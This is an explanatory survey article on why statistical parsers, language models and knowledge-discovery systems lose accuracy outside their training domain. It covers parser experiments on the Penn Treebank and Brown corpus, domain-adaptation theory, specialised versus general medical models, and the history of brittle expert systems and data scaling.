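# Why Statistical Language and Knowledge-Discovery Systems Fail Outside Their Domain

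## What it means for a system to fail outside its domain

Statistical language systems and knowledge-discovery systems learn from a corpus, a collection of example text or records, instead of following rules that a programmer has written out in full. They tend to do worse on material that differs from the corpus, and can do much worse even when the difference looks slight to a human reader. Researchers have measured these drops in performance since the 1990s but still disagree about what causes them and whether larger systems have overcome them.

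A language system takes in text and produces an analysis of it, or more text. A parser, which is an old and well-studied kind, works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, for instance whether "works" is a verb or a noun in "to see if advertising works". It learns from a treebank, a corpus in which people have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence by hand. The best-known English treebank is the Penn Treebank, which according to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini includes Wall Street Journal articles, IBM computer manuals, nursing notes and transcribed telephone conversations. The simplest statistical parser learns by counting. If a treebank contains 1,000 noun phrases and 200 of them consist of an article followed by a noun, that pattern gets a probability of 0.2. Given a new sentence, the parser multiplies the probabilities of the patterns in each possible analysis and returns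 the analysis with the highest product. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns instead by predicting text in a far larger corpus that nobody has to mark by hand, and people can then use it for many tasks.

A knowledge-discovery system searches text or data for facts, relations or predictions that nobody has yet recorded in usable form. One might read medical abstracts for links between drugs and diseases, while another might search hospital records for signs that come before an infection. Such a system usually learns patterns from cases with known answers, such as sentences in which an expert has marked the drug and the disease, and then applies them to cases nobody has examined. A system that mines abstracts often contains a statistical language system, such as a parser or a language model, so a misread sentence can turn into a false discovery.

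### Domains and tasks

A domain is a kind of text or data with its own vocabulary, structure and subject, such as financial news or hospital records. An in-domain test uses the same kind of material as the training data, and an out-of-domain test uses a different kind. A system is brittle if it performs much worse after a small move away from its training domain or task.

For decades, most tests were in-domain. Researchers split a body of text at random, trained a system on one part and tested it on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that this procedure requires only that the test items differ from the training items. Both sets still come from one source, with the same mix of topics and styles. Under such testing, parsing scores on the Penn Treebank rose from above 80 percent in the mid-1990s to as much as 96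 percent by 2020. This was real progress, but on text from one newspaper. Versley (2005) notes in *Parser evaluation across text types* that parser users may have little interest in more sentences from that newspaper.

The boundary of a domain is hard to define. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, give the usual formal definition, in which data are out-of-distribution when the test set comes from a different probability distribution than the training set. Taken literally, this covers nearly every test outside the laboratory, since even Monday's and Tuesday's editions of a newspaper differ statistically. Yang and colleagues also report that the field has no standard definition of an out-of-distribution example. In practice, researchers tend to draw the line by source, such as a particular newspaper or hospital, and the drop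 in performance they find depends partly on where they draw it.

A system can also face a new task on familiar text. A parser moved from news to fiction is in a new domain, but its task is the same because it still produces grammatical trees and is scored the same way. If researchers instead want answers to questions about news articles, the task changes while the domain stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues treat generalisation across domains and generalisation across tasks as separate types, and a system may manage one without the other. A person who can follow the grammar of a news report can usually answer a simple question about it, but a parser can only produce trees. Language models, which return some reply to almost any request, were the first systems that researchers could routinely test on adjacent tasks without building a new system.

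### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data a system later meets. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer to it. A corpus reflects a joint distribution *P(x, y)*, which records how often each input occurs together with each answer. This joint distribution factors in two ways:

*P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)*

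Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P(x)*, changes, but the relation between inputs and right answers, *P(y | x)*, stays the same. For example, a sorting machine that learned to read postcodes from typed envelopes might be given handwritten ones, where a seven can take shapes that the training data never contained. A system that had learned the full relation between shapes and digits would lose no accuracy. Real systems lose accuracy because they learned the relation only where they had examples.

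Label shift changes the proportions of the answers. Suppose that 80 percent of coughing patients with influenza have a fever, as do 20 percent of those without it. In January, when 40 percent of a doctor's coughing patients have influenza, the probability that one with a fever has it is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73 percent. In July, when only 5 percent have influenza, that probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. The fever rate in each group is unchanged, so *P(x | y)* is the same, but January's rule of thumb that a fever means influenza is now wrong for most patients with a fever. A doctor who knows the new proportions can correct for the shift with simple arithmetic.

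Concept shift is a change in *P(y | x)*, so that the same input calls for a different answer. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region. A customer who orders a "coke" in one state wants a particular cola, and in another may want any fizzy drink. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change in this way over time. Training on more data from the first region cannot correct this kind of error, because it reinforces that region's answer.

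Actual moves between domains mix these kinds of change. Schneider's *Adapting a parser to historical English* tested a parser whose statistics came from the Penn Treebank on English from the seventeenth century onwards. One letter contained the words "whom I easilie beleife the finest yong woman". The program that labels words for the parser had no entry for "easilie" and marked it as a verb, since in modern English a verb typically follows "I", and many verbs end in *-e*. The parser then attached "I" to this supposed verb. The old spelling that led to this error is a change in the inputs. In another sentence, "I have but little of his company", "but" means "only", a use missing from the parser's grammar, which is closer to a change in the right answer. Precision and recall, the two measures explained next, were above 80 percent on twentieth-century text and about 70 percent on text from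 the 1600s. Schneider checked only 25 sentences per century, so the size of the fall is approximate.

### Precision, recall, F-score and relative error

Researchers score a parser by comparing the phrases in its output with the phrases that human annotators marked in the same sentences. A phrase is correct if it covers the same words and carries the same label as an annotated phrase. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' phrases that the parser found. Schneider describes precision as a measure of how correct the output is and recall as a measure of how complete it is.

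Suppose the annotators marked 12 phrases, and the parser proposes 10, of which 8 are right. Precision is 8/10, or 80 percent, and recall is 8/12, or about 67 percent. The F-score combines the two by taking their harmonic mean:

*F = 2PR / (P + R)*

This gives about 73 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a parser can't get a high F-score by doing well on only one of them. For example, a parser that proposed a single phrase and got it right would have 100 percent precision but 8 percent recall. The ordinary average of the two is 54 percent, while the F-score is 15 percent.

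Knowledge-discovery systems use the same measures, but for facts or relations instead of phrases. This makes recall much harder to establish, because nobody has a complete list of undiscovered facts.

A fall in F-score from 95 to 90 and a fall from 60 to 55 are both losses of five points, but the first doubles the number of errors and the second adds an eighth. Relative error increase captures the difference. Treating the error *E* as 100 minus the F-score, it is

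*(E_out − E_in) / E_in*

where *E_in* is the error on in-domain data and *E_out* the error on out-of-domain data.

### Gildea's experiment

The linguistic case that later authors cite most often for these measures is small. Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, compared the Penn Treebank's Wall Street Journal text, on which nearly everyone trained and tested parsers, with its text from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English balanced across many genres. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, describe the Brown sections annotated for grammar as mainly fiction, including science fiction, romance, mystery and humour. Both texts are edited modern English prose, annotated under the same scheme.

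The table takes its precision and recall figures for Gildea's parser from Roark and Bacchiani's *Supervised and unsupervised PCFG adaptation to novel domains* and its F-scores from McClosky and colleagues. Because of rounding, an F-score calculated from the printed precision and recall can differ in its last digit from the one in the table. All four rows cover sentences of 40 words or fewer.

| Training text | Test text | Precision | Recall | F-score | Error |
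|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Journal | 86.6 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 13.6 |
| Journal | Brown | 81.0 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.6 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| Journal and Brown | Brown | 84.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 15.7 |

The Journal-trained parser's F-score fell by 5.8 points on Brown, which raised its error from 13.6 to 19.4, or by about 43 percent. Bikel (2004), in *Intricacies of Collins' Parsing Model*, calculates that Gildea's parser, a re-implementation of an influential design by Michael Collins, made about 17 percent more errors than Collins's own version. The change of text therefore increased error far more than the imperfect re-implementation did.

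A mismatch between training and test text can explain only part of the 5.8-point drop. The parser trained on Brown itself scored only 84.0 on Brown, so switching to the matching corpus recovers 3.4 points. The other 2.4 must reflect either harder sentences or the smaller Brown training set, which had roughly 413,000 words against the Journal's 950,000. The 3.4 points probably understate the benefit of matching text, because the Brown parser did better with less than half the data.

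Gildea then trained the parser on both corpora together. This more than tripled the training text for the Brown test and raised the F-score from 84.0 to 84.3. Gildea concluded that even a large quantity of out-of-domain text is of little use to this kind of parser.

Roark and Bacchiani showed that the conclusion was too strong. Gildea had pooled the two corpora and weighted every sentence equally, so the larger Journal corpus dominated the totals. Using their own parser, Roark and Bacchiani tuned the relative weight of the two corpora on a separate portion of Brown, and the gain rose to nearly a full point. It reached 2.5 points when in-domain text was scarce. They also found that the parser's settings caused part of the original loss. Tuning those settings on a little Brown text, with the grammar still learned from the Journal, raised precision on Brown from 80.9 to 82.3.

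Roark and Bacchiani also objected that the Brown corpus "is not really a domain", since it mixes many. A more natural test is to train on the mixed corpus and test on the newspaper, which Gildea had not reported doing. Roark and Bacchiani's Brown-trained parser had an F-score of 84.7 on Brown and about 75.7 on the Journal, a relative error increase of about 59 percent. A parser that they trained on just 2,000 Journal sentences did better on the Journal than the one trained on nearly 20,000 Brown sentences, so the small size of the Brown training set probably does not explain the drop. At this scale, training on a mixture of genres did not prevent a loss of accuracy on a genre the mixture left out.

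Relative error increase can be misleading when used to compare systems. McClosky and colleagues report that Eugene Charniak's parser had an F-score of 89.7 on the Journal and 82.9 on Brown. Its error grew by 66 percent, against 43 percent for Gildea's, yet it was the better parser on both corpora. When a system makes few errors in its own domain, even an ordinary loss elsewhere is a large relative increase. Anyone choosing a parser for fiction should look at the out-of-domain score itself, because the relative increase measures only how misleading the in-domain score would have been.

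### What the parser had learned from one newspaper

Gildea also asked which parts of the parser's statistics were tied to the corpus. Besides counting phrase patterns, parsers of this type label each phrase with its most important word, the head, and collect two kinds of statistics about heads. Single-word statistics record what kinds of phrase tend to appear around a given word, such as whether a verb usually takes an object. Word-pair statistics record how likely one word is to depend on another, such as "stocks" on "stabilized". Many researchers believed that word pairs explained much of these parsers' success, because the pairs seemed to capture some of a sentence's meaning.

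Gildea removed the word-pair statistics and tested the parser again. Klein and Manning, in *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing*, report that performance fell by at most 0.5 percent on text from the training domain, the Wall Street Journal, and not at all on text from a different domain. Any gain from word pairs was therefore specific to the Journal.

Gildea attributed the small effect to sparse data, and Klein and Manning agreed, observing that even in a million words of financial news, "stocks stabilized" occurs once and "stocks skyrocketed" never. Bikel, in *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model*, later found that word-pair statistics made little difference for another reason, which was that the probabilities were almost the same with or without the second word. Averaged over all the analyses that a parser considers, including the many it discards, the statistics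 were available only 1.49 percent of the time, which seemed to confirm the sparse-data account, but they were available 28.8 percent of the time along the path to the analysis that the parser finally chose.

Word pairs therefore account for little of the loss. Removing them narrows the 5.8-point gap between the Journal and Brown by half a point, but only because the parser gets slightly worse on the Journal. It does not improve on Brown. The rest of the gap comes from the greater difficulty of the Brown sentences and from statistics the parser needs, such as how often each phrase pattern occurs and how single words behave. These statistics are useful in both corpora, but their values differ.

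There are four competing views on why losses of this kind occur and whether they will last. One is that each domain needs its own system. Another is that broader data and larger models cure the problem, and a third is that they only hide it. The fourth is that learners pick up patterns that hold only in their training data, however large that data is. These views differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether accuracy rises more outside the training domain than inside it. A related measure, effective robustness, is how far a system's out-of-domain accuracy exceeds what its in-domain accuracy would predict. The second question is whether the test questions are new to the systems or have leaked into their training data (contamination). The third is whether systems keep a skill when someone changes a familiar task, and the fourth is whether systems built to find new knowledge work beyond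 known cases.

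## The case for building a separate system for each domain

Gildea's parser did better on the Brown corpus when it learned from Brown than when it learned from more than twice as much text from elsewhere. One response to such results is to build a separate system for each domain. On this view, domains differ in sentence structure as well as vocabulary, so part of what a system learns in one domain is wrong in another, and text from elsewhere dilutes the relevant statistics. Wasi (2026) defends this approach in *Position*, arguing that biomedical language processing needs specialised systems because large general models are poorly suited to work in which mistakes have such serious consequences.

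### Sekine's comparison of eight domains

Sekine, in *The Domain Dependence of Parsing* (1997), tested the idea on the Brown corpus, whose fifteen sections include press reportage and romance. Sekine split every annotated sentence into its smallest grammatical patterns, each a phrase and its immediate parts, and counted them. In press reportage, the most common pattern was a preposition followed by a noun phrase, at 8.4 percent of the total. In romance, the most common was a pronoun standing alone as a noun phrase, at 9.5 percent, and the preposition pattern made up 5.8 percent.

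Some patterns occurred mostly in one section. The phrase "The $40,000,000 budget" consists of an article, a dollar sign, a number and a noun. Of the 17 examples of this pattern in the corpus, 12 came from press reportage. The religion section had 14 of the 16 examples of the pattern in "St. Peter 1:4". A parser that has learned these patterns gains very little from them in other kinds of text.

Sekine compared whole sections using cross-entropy, which measures how badly the pattern frequencies of one section predict the patterns in another. To see how well romance predicts press reportage, for example, one looks up the probability of each press pattern in the romance statistics, takes the negative logarithm of each, and averages the results. A pattern that is rare in romance adds a large value, so a higher cross-entropy means a worse match.

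Press reportage had a cross-entropy of 5.13 when predicted from its own word frequencies, 5.35 from those of editorials and 5.55 from those of romance. The first figure had to be the lowest, because no other frequencies can predict a text better than its own. Comparisons between different sections showed that most kinds of fiction were close to one another. Frequencies from mystery stories predicted general fiction with a cross-entropy of 5.14, against 5.32 for press reportage.

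Sekine then parsed texts from eight sections, four non-fiction and four fiction, using four grammars for each text. One grammar came from the text's own section, one from an equal mix of all eight sections, one from the non-fiction sections and one from the fiction sections. Each grammar was trained on about the same amount of text, usually 24 samples or roughly 48,000 words, which excluded the test text. The table shows F-scores for two of the eight sections, calculated from Sekine's precision and recall.

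| Source of the grammar | Press reportage | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Same section | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| Same class (non-fiction or fiction) | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| All eight sections | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Other class | 60.7 | 62.0 |

In all eight tests, the best grammar came from the same section or class as the test text, never from all eight sections combined. For general fiction, mystery and adventure stories, the broader fiction grammar beat the section's own. Sekine argues that 24 samples are too few to cover all the patterns in a section, so text from similar sections supplies the missing ones. This complicates the case for one system per domain, because it suggests that the useful unit may sometimes be fiction as a whole and sometimes a single genre.

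Mixed text is usually easier to get than text from a single domain, so Sekine also measured how much more of it would make up for the mismatch. For press reportage, a parser needed three to four times as much mixed or non-fiction text to match a grammar from 24 press samples. The non-fiction collection that reached this level had 92 samples. About 23 of them were press reportage, so the other 69 appear to have added nothing. For romance, by contrast, less than twice as much general fiction text was enough.

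Sekine also found that accuracy levelled off after only 20,000 to 60,000 words of training text, which would mean that separate grammars need little data. That finding is less secure because the parser used a very simple grammar with only two kinds of phrase, and with larger training sets it ran out of memory on some long sentences. Gildea's parser was later trained on several times as much Brown text and was far more accurate, so the plateau may have been a limit of Sekine's parser.

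The rules of English are much the same in a brochure and an encyclopedia, but the most likely reading of an ambiguous sentence can differ. Even a system built on a grammar written by linguists can therefore benefit from training on text from its own domain. *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars* (MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues, 2010) tested such a grammar on hiking brochures and on Wikipedia articles about computational linguistics. The grammar lists the possible analyses of a sentence, often hundreds of them, and a statistical component trained on a treebank chooses one. Training that component on text from the matching domain raised the share of sentences with an entirely correct analysis by 10 to 16 percent.

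### Measuring the distance between domains

Builders of separate systems must decide when two kinds of text differ enough to need them. In *Correlating Natural Language Parser Performance with Statistical Measures of the Text*, Zhang and Wang looked for simple signs that a parser would do poorly on a text, using measures that require no hand-marked answers. They divided the annotated Brown text into 97 sets of about 250 sentences and ran five parsers on each. They also measured each set's average sentence length, the share of its words that were missing from the Wall Street Journal training text, and the share of its three-word sequences of word classes (such as article, adjective, noun) that were missing.

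Together these three measures correlated fairly well with accuracy, at 0.60 to 0.81 depending on the parser (1 would be a perfect correlation). Long sentences were the biggest problem for a parser with a hand-written grammar, while unfamiliar sequences of word classes were the biggest problem for one that builds its analysis step by step. How far apart two texts are in practice therefore depends on the parser.

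Plank's *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains* added perplexity, which measures how poorly a simple language model trained on the original corpus predicts the words of the new text. It is cross-entropy on a different scale, applied to words instead of grammatical patterns. On Dutch Wikipedia articles, perplexity correlated most strongly with accuracy for all three parsers that Plank tested (−0.68, −0.57 and −0.33). These figures leave out three articles about cycling races that consisted mostly of lists of winners. With those articles included, two of the three correlations were close to zero. A list of names has very high perplexity but almost no grammar to get wrong, so a measure of distance can wrongly predict that a text will be hard to parse.

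### A limit on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that relates distance to error. Their theory covers systems that choose between two answers, such as spam and not spam. The source is the domain that supplied the training examples, and the target is the domain where people will use the system. Leaving out a term that allows for limited samples, the result is

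*target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ*

The source error is the system's error rate in its own domain. The second term depends on the divergence, *d*, between the two domains. Ben-David and colleagues define it by comparing how often two models disagree on source text and on target text. The largest gap between those two rates, across every pair of models the learning method could produce, is ½*d*. If the gap is large, two models can agree almost always on source text and still give different answers on target text, so good results in the source domain are weak evidence about results in the target domain.

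Computing *d* exactly is usually impractical, so Ben-David and colleagues estimate a related quantity by training a classifier to tell source text from target text. The domains are close for this kind of model if the classifier does no better than guessing, and far apart if it is nearly always right. The method needs only unlabeled text from both domains.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source-domain and target-domain error rates that any single model of the chosen kind can reach. It measures how much the correct answers for the same input differ between the two domains.

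Suppose a company trains a spam filter on office mail and gives it to a new user. The filter is wrong on 5 percent of office mail, ½*d* is 10 percent, and the best single filter would be wrong on 1 percent of office mail and 2 percent of the user's mail, so λ is 3 percent. The filter's error on the new user's mail is then at most 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 percent. If the company retrains the filter on mail from many kinds of people, the training mail will probably resemble the new user's more closely. If ½*d* falls to 4 percent, the source error rises to 6 percent because the mail is more varied, and λ stays the same, the limit falls to 13 percent. Broader data can therefore help even when none of it comes from the target domain.

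Now suppose that newsletters make up 20 percent of the mail in both places, and that the office staff regard them as spam while the new user wants to read them. A filter that sees only the message must get each kind of newsletter wrong in one place or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 20 percent, so at least one of them must be 10 percent or more. Collecting more mail from either place cannot change this, because λ would still be at least 20 percent. This is the same concept shift as in the soft drink example, and it is the strongest argument for building separate systems.

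However, a large λ rules out a single model for both domains only within the class of models under consideration. A filter that also takes the recipient's identity as input can classify each recipient's mail correctly, so λ can be small for filters of that kind.

The formula gives a ceiling on the error, and the actual error may be far lower. To test their ideas, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of other products to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, then tested them on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone put the ceiling above 50 percent, the error rate of guessing. The distances still ranked the products correctly, since classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing.

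They also worked out when a learner should ignore source data from other domains. With values close to those in the review experiment, the threshold was about 3,130 labelled examples from the target domain. Above that, according to the theory, it is better to train on target examples alone, even if the supply of source examples is unlimited, because the source data bias the model towards slightly wrong answers. The threshold comes from a loose bound, so the exact number shouldn't be taken literally, but their experiments also showed that source data became less useful once there was enough target data.

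### Keeping shared and separate knowledge in one system

A system for computer hardware reviews can reuse the knowledge that "the" is an article, but it must learn that "monitor" is more likely to be a noun in the reviews, although it is more likely to be a verb in the Wall Street Journal. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2007) presents a simple way to keep shared and domain-specific knowledge apart within a single system.

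A statistical system that labels words with their parts of speech describes each word by a list of features, such as "this word is *monitor*", and learns a weight for each feature and label. Daumé's method makes three copies of every feature. One copy is active in all text, one only in source-domain text and one only in target-domain text. If *x* is the original list of features, a source example becomes ⟨*x*, *x*, 0⟩ and a target example becomes ⟨*x*, 0, *x*⟩. An ordinary learning program trained on these examples can put the weight for "the" on the shared copy, while giving the source copy of "monitor" weights that favour a verb and the target copy weights that favour a noun.

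Daumé compared this method with training on the source text alone, on the target text alone and on both pooled. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels in three of the tests. In the first, the task was to label each word with its part of speech, and the source was the Wall Street Journal. In the other two, the task was to divide sentences into simple phrases, and the source was several other parts of the Penn Treebank.

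| Target text | Source only | Target only | Pooled | Copied features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
| Telephone conversations | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 3.51 |
| Romance fiction | 4.82 | 5.62 | 4.63 | 4.78 |

For medical abstracts, about 11,000 words of target text gave far better results than 950,000 words of newspaper text, and simply pooling the two made the labeller worse than using the target text alone. With copied features, adding the same newspaper text improved the results. For romance fiction, however, roughly ten times as much text from other sources gave better results than the target text, simple pooling was better still, and copying the features did not help. Most of the other Brown sections showed the same pattern. Daumé suggests that these domains were too similar for separate weights to be worthwhile, which fits Sekine's finding that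 a moderate amount of related fiction can replace romance text.

Language models allowed another compromise, which was to start with a general model and specialise it. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) started with RoBERTa, which had learned to fill in missing words in 160 gigabytes of general English text. They continued the same training on text from one domain, such as several billion words and word fragments from biomedical papers, before fine-tuning the model for a task in that domain. The extra training on domain text needs no hand-marked answers.

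The method helped most in domains unlike RoBERTa's original corpus. Gururangan and colleagues measured similarity by how many of their 10,000 most frequent words a domain and the corpus shared. The F-score rose from 81.9 to 84.2 for identifying relations between chemicals and proteins, and from 63.0 to 75.4 for identifying why one computer science paper cites another, though the citation test had only 139 items and its scores varied considerably between runs. The score for sorting news articles by topic, a kind of text RoBERTa had already been trained on, stayed at 93.9.

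As a control, Gururangan and colleagues tested whether any additional text would have helped as much by giving the model extra training on an irrelevant domain, such as product reviews before a biomedical task. This lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, left one unchanged and raised two. Training on the relevant domain raised those two scores by more, so relevance mattered more than volume. Extra training on only the task's own unlabeled text, a much smaller corpus, beat training on the whole domain on five of the eight tasks, so a category like "biomedical papers" was apparently too broad for some tasks.

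### Specialised and general models in medicine

Medicine is a demanding test of this view because it has its own vocabulary, a large literature and a strong incentive to specialise. The fairest comparison is between a general model and a medical version of the same model. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical questions and tasks, and calculated each model's win rate against the others. On tasks with checkable answers, medical training raised the win rate of Google's small Gemma 3 model from 0.321 to 0.378 and that of a larger one from 0.461 to 0.502. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17 and 20 percent for two medical models over the general models they came from.

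Medical training does not always help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general Llama model with UltraMedical, a medical version of it, on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. An analysis of its internal parts suggested that fine-tuning had made the model rely too heavily on the parts that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues further trained small models on German medical text. The models became much more competitive with a general model over three times their size, but they also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

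Specialised training adds some knowledge that a model could instead look up. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. When the models had to rely on memory, automated judges rated conclusions from the medical version of Gemma significantly higher than those from the general version. When both versions received source material, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference.

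Even if medical training improves a model, a buyer may do better by choosing a stronger general model. In the tests by Warner and colleagues, a newer general model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, had a win rate of about 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a medical Gemma model of similar size. The highest win rate on the checkable tasks was 0.663, for Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while the best medical model reached 0.598. On open-ended tasks, two general models from OpenAI came first and a medical model third. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* also found that the small model with the highest average score had no medical tuning. Medical training improved most of the models that received it, but often by less than the difference between successive generations of general models.

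The best-known and most disputed comparison of this kind is *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It tested two assistants sold to doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models on 1,000 items, and the general models scored higher. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the later journal version, one reviewer wrote that the first draft's design and conclusions contained "fundamental flaws", but accepted that its basic observation might be correct. The assistants and the general models also differ in much besides specialisation, including the software around them, so the result is better evidence about which product scores higher than about the value of medical training. Spichak, reporting on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evidence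 on whether either kind of system improves patient outcomes.

The case for specialising is strongest for hospital records, because they contain abbreviations, codes and habits of writing that seldom appear in public text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical notes matched or beat much larger general models. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, a family of models trained on a mixture of web text and records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and tested it on predictions that affect how a hospital runs. General models had an AUC between 1.6 and 27 percent lower than smaller models trained and fine-tuned on clinical notes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who will have some outcome above one who won't.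 The general models had not been fine-tuned for these predictions, so the gap reflects training on the task as well as knowledge of the domain.

A specialised model can also be tied too closely to the place that produced its data. Many models of patient records read medical codes directly, and those codes vary from site to site. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) replaced the codes with plain descriptions that a general language model could read. It then used the model's internal representation of each patient to make predictions. This worked about as well as a specialised record model across 15 clinical tasks, though the specialised model needed less computation. On data from the UK Biobank, the general model was significantly better on some tasks, mainly because it recognised more of the vocabulary.

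## The case that broader data and larger models make systems general

One view is that systems fail outside their domains because they have learned too little. A single system should work almost everywhere if its model is large enough and it learns from enough varied data. The alternative, a separate system for each domain, requires building another whenever the material changes. The argument for a single system grew out of the failures in the 1980s of programs that did not learn from data.

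### Expert systems and the word "brittle"

An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying rules, which its builders usually write by hand after questioning specialists. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that in its intended use it scored higher than practising physicians and about as high as experts in bacterial disease. But if a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy notes that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

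McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no warning when a case fell outside it. A drop in F-score reflects the errors but not the lack of warning, which may matter more to a doctor.

McCarthy attributed this to a lack of common sense. *Common Sense Reasoning* gives the same explanation for the failings of a program about skin diseases, whose rules were useless for any object outside its domain. Such a program contains no information that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

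### Two cures from the 1980s

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed writing down the missing common sense. They argued that people in an unexpected situation fall back on more general knowledge, which expert systems don't have. One of their examples is a rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. In an ordinary expert system, "asks" is only the name of an operation that returns yes, no or unknown. In Cyc, asking was a kind of communicating, which had conditions such as the listener understanding the speaker. Cyc could therefore infer exceptions that nobody had entered for this rule, such as the patient misunderstanding the question or preferring not to answer truthfully.

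The plan was to encode by hand about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the knowledge their writers took for granted. Readers of a three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel, needed to know, among other things, that a fuel stores energy for release at another time or place. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add about 30,000 more articles by copying and editing the closest existing entry for each.

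John Holland, a computer scientist known for algorithms modelled on evolution, wanted programs to learn their own rules. Holland's "Escaping Brittleness" (1986) describes classifier systems, which hold many simple rules that each pair a condition with an action. A rule gains strength when its action leads to a reward, and the program makes new rules by recombining parts of strong ones. Rules with broad conditions cover most situations, and narrower rules override them in exceptional cases, so the program may still have a rule to apply in a situation it has never encountered. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, quotes a book in which Holland and colleagues promise learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems in AI".

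Lenat sought breadth in the knowledge a program starts with, while Holland sought it in a learning method that could serve any domain. Lenat and colleagues doubted that learning could come first. Decades of work had convinced them that learning programs failed to scale up because they started with so little knowledge, and that people learn new things mainly by comparing them with what they already know.

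Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports that 35 years of work produced tens of millions of rules, and presents Cyc as an alternative to statistical models that cannot generalise across domains. This is a company's account of its own product. Lenat and colleagues had hoped Cyc would become the common foundation for other AI programs, but models that learn from text took that role instead. Still, the reasoning behind pre-training, in which a model learns from a large general corpus before it learns a task, is close to Lenat's point that knowledge makes further learning easier.

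### The argument for more data

In the 1990s, language researchers mostly compared learning methods on the same small corpora. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained existing methods on a thousand times more text. The task was to use the surrounding words to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". This task needs no annotators, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. The training text, up to a billion words, came from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose. Banko and Brill tested the methods on a million words of the Wall Street Journal and kept that newspaper out of the training text.

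In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill found that accuracy was still rising at a billion words, with each tenfold increase in text adding roughly the same amount. A smaller experiment would not have shown this, since the accuracy of one method trained only on the million-word Brown corpus seemed to be levelling off by the end. With varied text, their worst method trained on about 20 million words beat their best trained on one million. A very simple method, which used only the words immediately before and after the gap, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Comparisons on small corpora were therefore a poor guide to which method was better.

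Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent, the sentence contained an informative word that the training text lacked, so more text might help. In another 42 percent, the nearby words did not settle the choice, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and more text would not help a method that used only those words. A model that uses more of the sentence might do better, which is a reason to want larger models as well as more data. The experiment is weaker evidence for broader data, because training sets of every size drew on the same mixture of sources.

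Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), turned such results into a general recommendation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*: "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" built on less. They pointed to translation systems that consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and to a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which worked poorly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions. They argued that for many tasks, a billion or so examples amount to "a closed set" that covers the distinctions people care about. Encoding knowledge by hand was far too expensive by comparison. One project had spent $10,000 per page to encode a chemistry textbook for a reasoning program.

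The argument for broader data and larger models depends on coverage. If the training data contain nearly everything, few inputs fall outside them, and the system does not have to find patterns that carry over from one domain to another. But this gives no reason to expect the system to succeed on material missing from the data.

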